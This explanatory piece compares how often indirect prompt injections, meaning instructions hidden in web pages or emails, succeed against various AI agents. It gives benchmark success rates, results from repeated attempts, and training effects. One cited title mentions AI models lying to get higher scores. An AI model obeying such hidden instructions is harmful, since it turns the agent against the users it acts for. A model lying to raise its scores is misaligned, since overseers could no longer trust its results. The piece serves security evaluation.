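Recent measurements of language models mostly concern agents, which can read web pages and emails and take actions for a user. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in those pages or emails, hoping the agent will follow them. Testers can give successive models the same set of attacks and count how often at least one of a fixed number of attempts succeeds.

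Anthropic published such a comparison for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, using a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. The attack success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, according to ThreatCluster's *Claude Opus 5 Achieves 2% Success Rate Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*. The rate for OpenAI's models hardly changed between generations, from 20.8% for GPT-5.5 to 20.0% for Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

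Two other versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, were easier to attack, at 30.4% and 43.9%. Sol, the most capable model in that family, was also the most robust, as Armstrong would expect. But Sol was still ten times as vulnerable as Opus 5, and general ability is unlikely to explain that gap. New models differ in their training against attacks as well as in ability, and these tests do not separate the effects of the two.

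Gray Swan later published its own comparison, the Frontier Hazard Tracker. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the success rate within 15 attacks was 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, with Anthropic's models close behind, and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations and controls the findings, which makes them more independent than a developer's account of its own model.

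A model that resists most attacks in a fixed set may not resist a persistent attacker as well. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If each attempt independently had a 4.7% chance of success, a hundred attempts would succeed about 99% of the time. The observed 63% suggests that some situations resisted repeated attacks, although attacks eventually succeeded in most.

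People can also adapt their attacks to a new model. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people attacked 13 leading models, and at least one attack succeeded against each model. Automated attackers may be stronger than people, since OpenAI reports that its automated attacker succeeded against GPT-5.1 in far more scenarios than people did.

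Training on such attacks raises the same problem of variety as in Go. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes agents that became easier to hijack in three of four tests when researchers retrained them on a larger but more repetitive collection of attacks.
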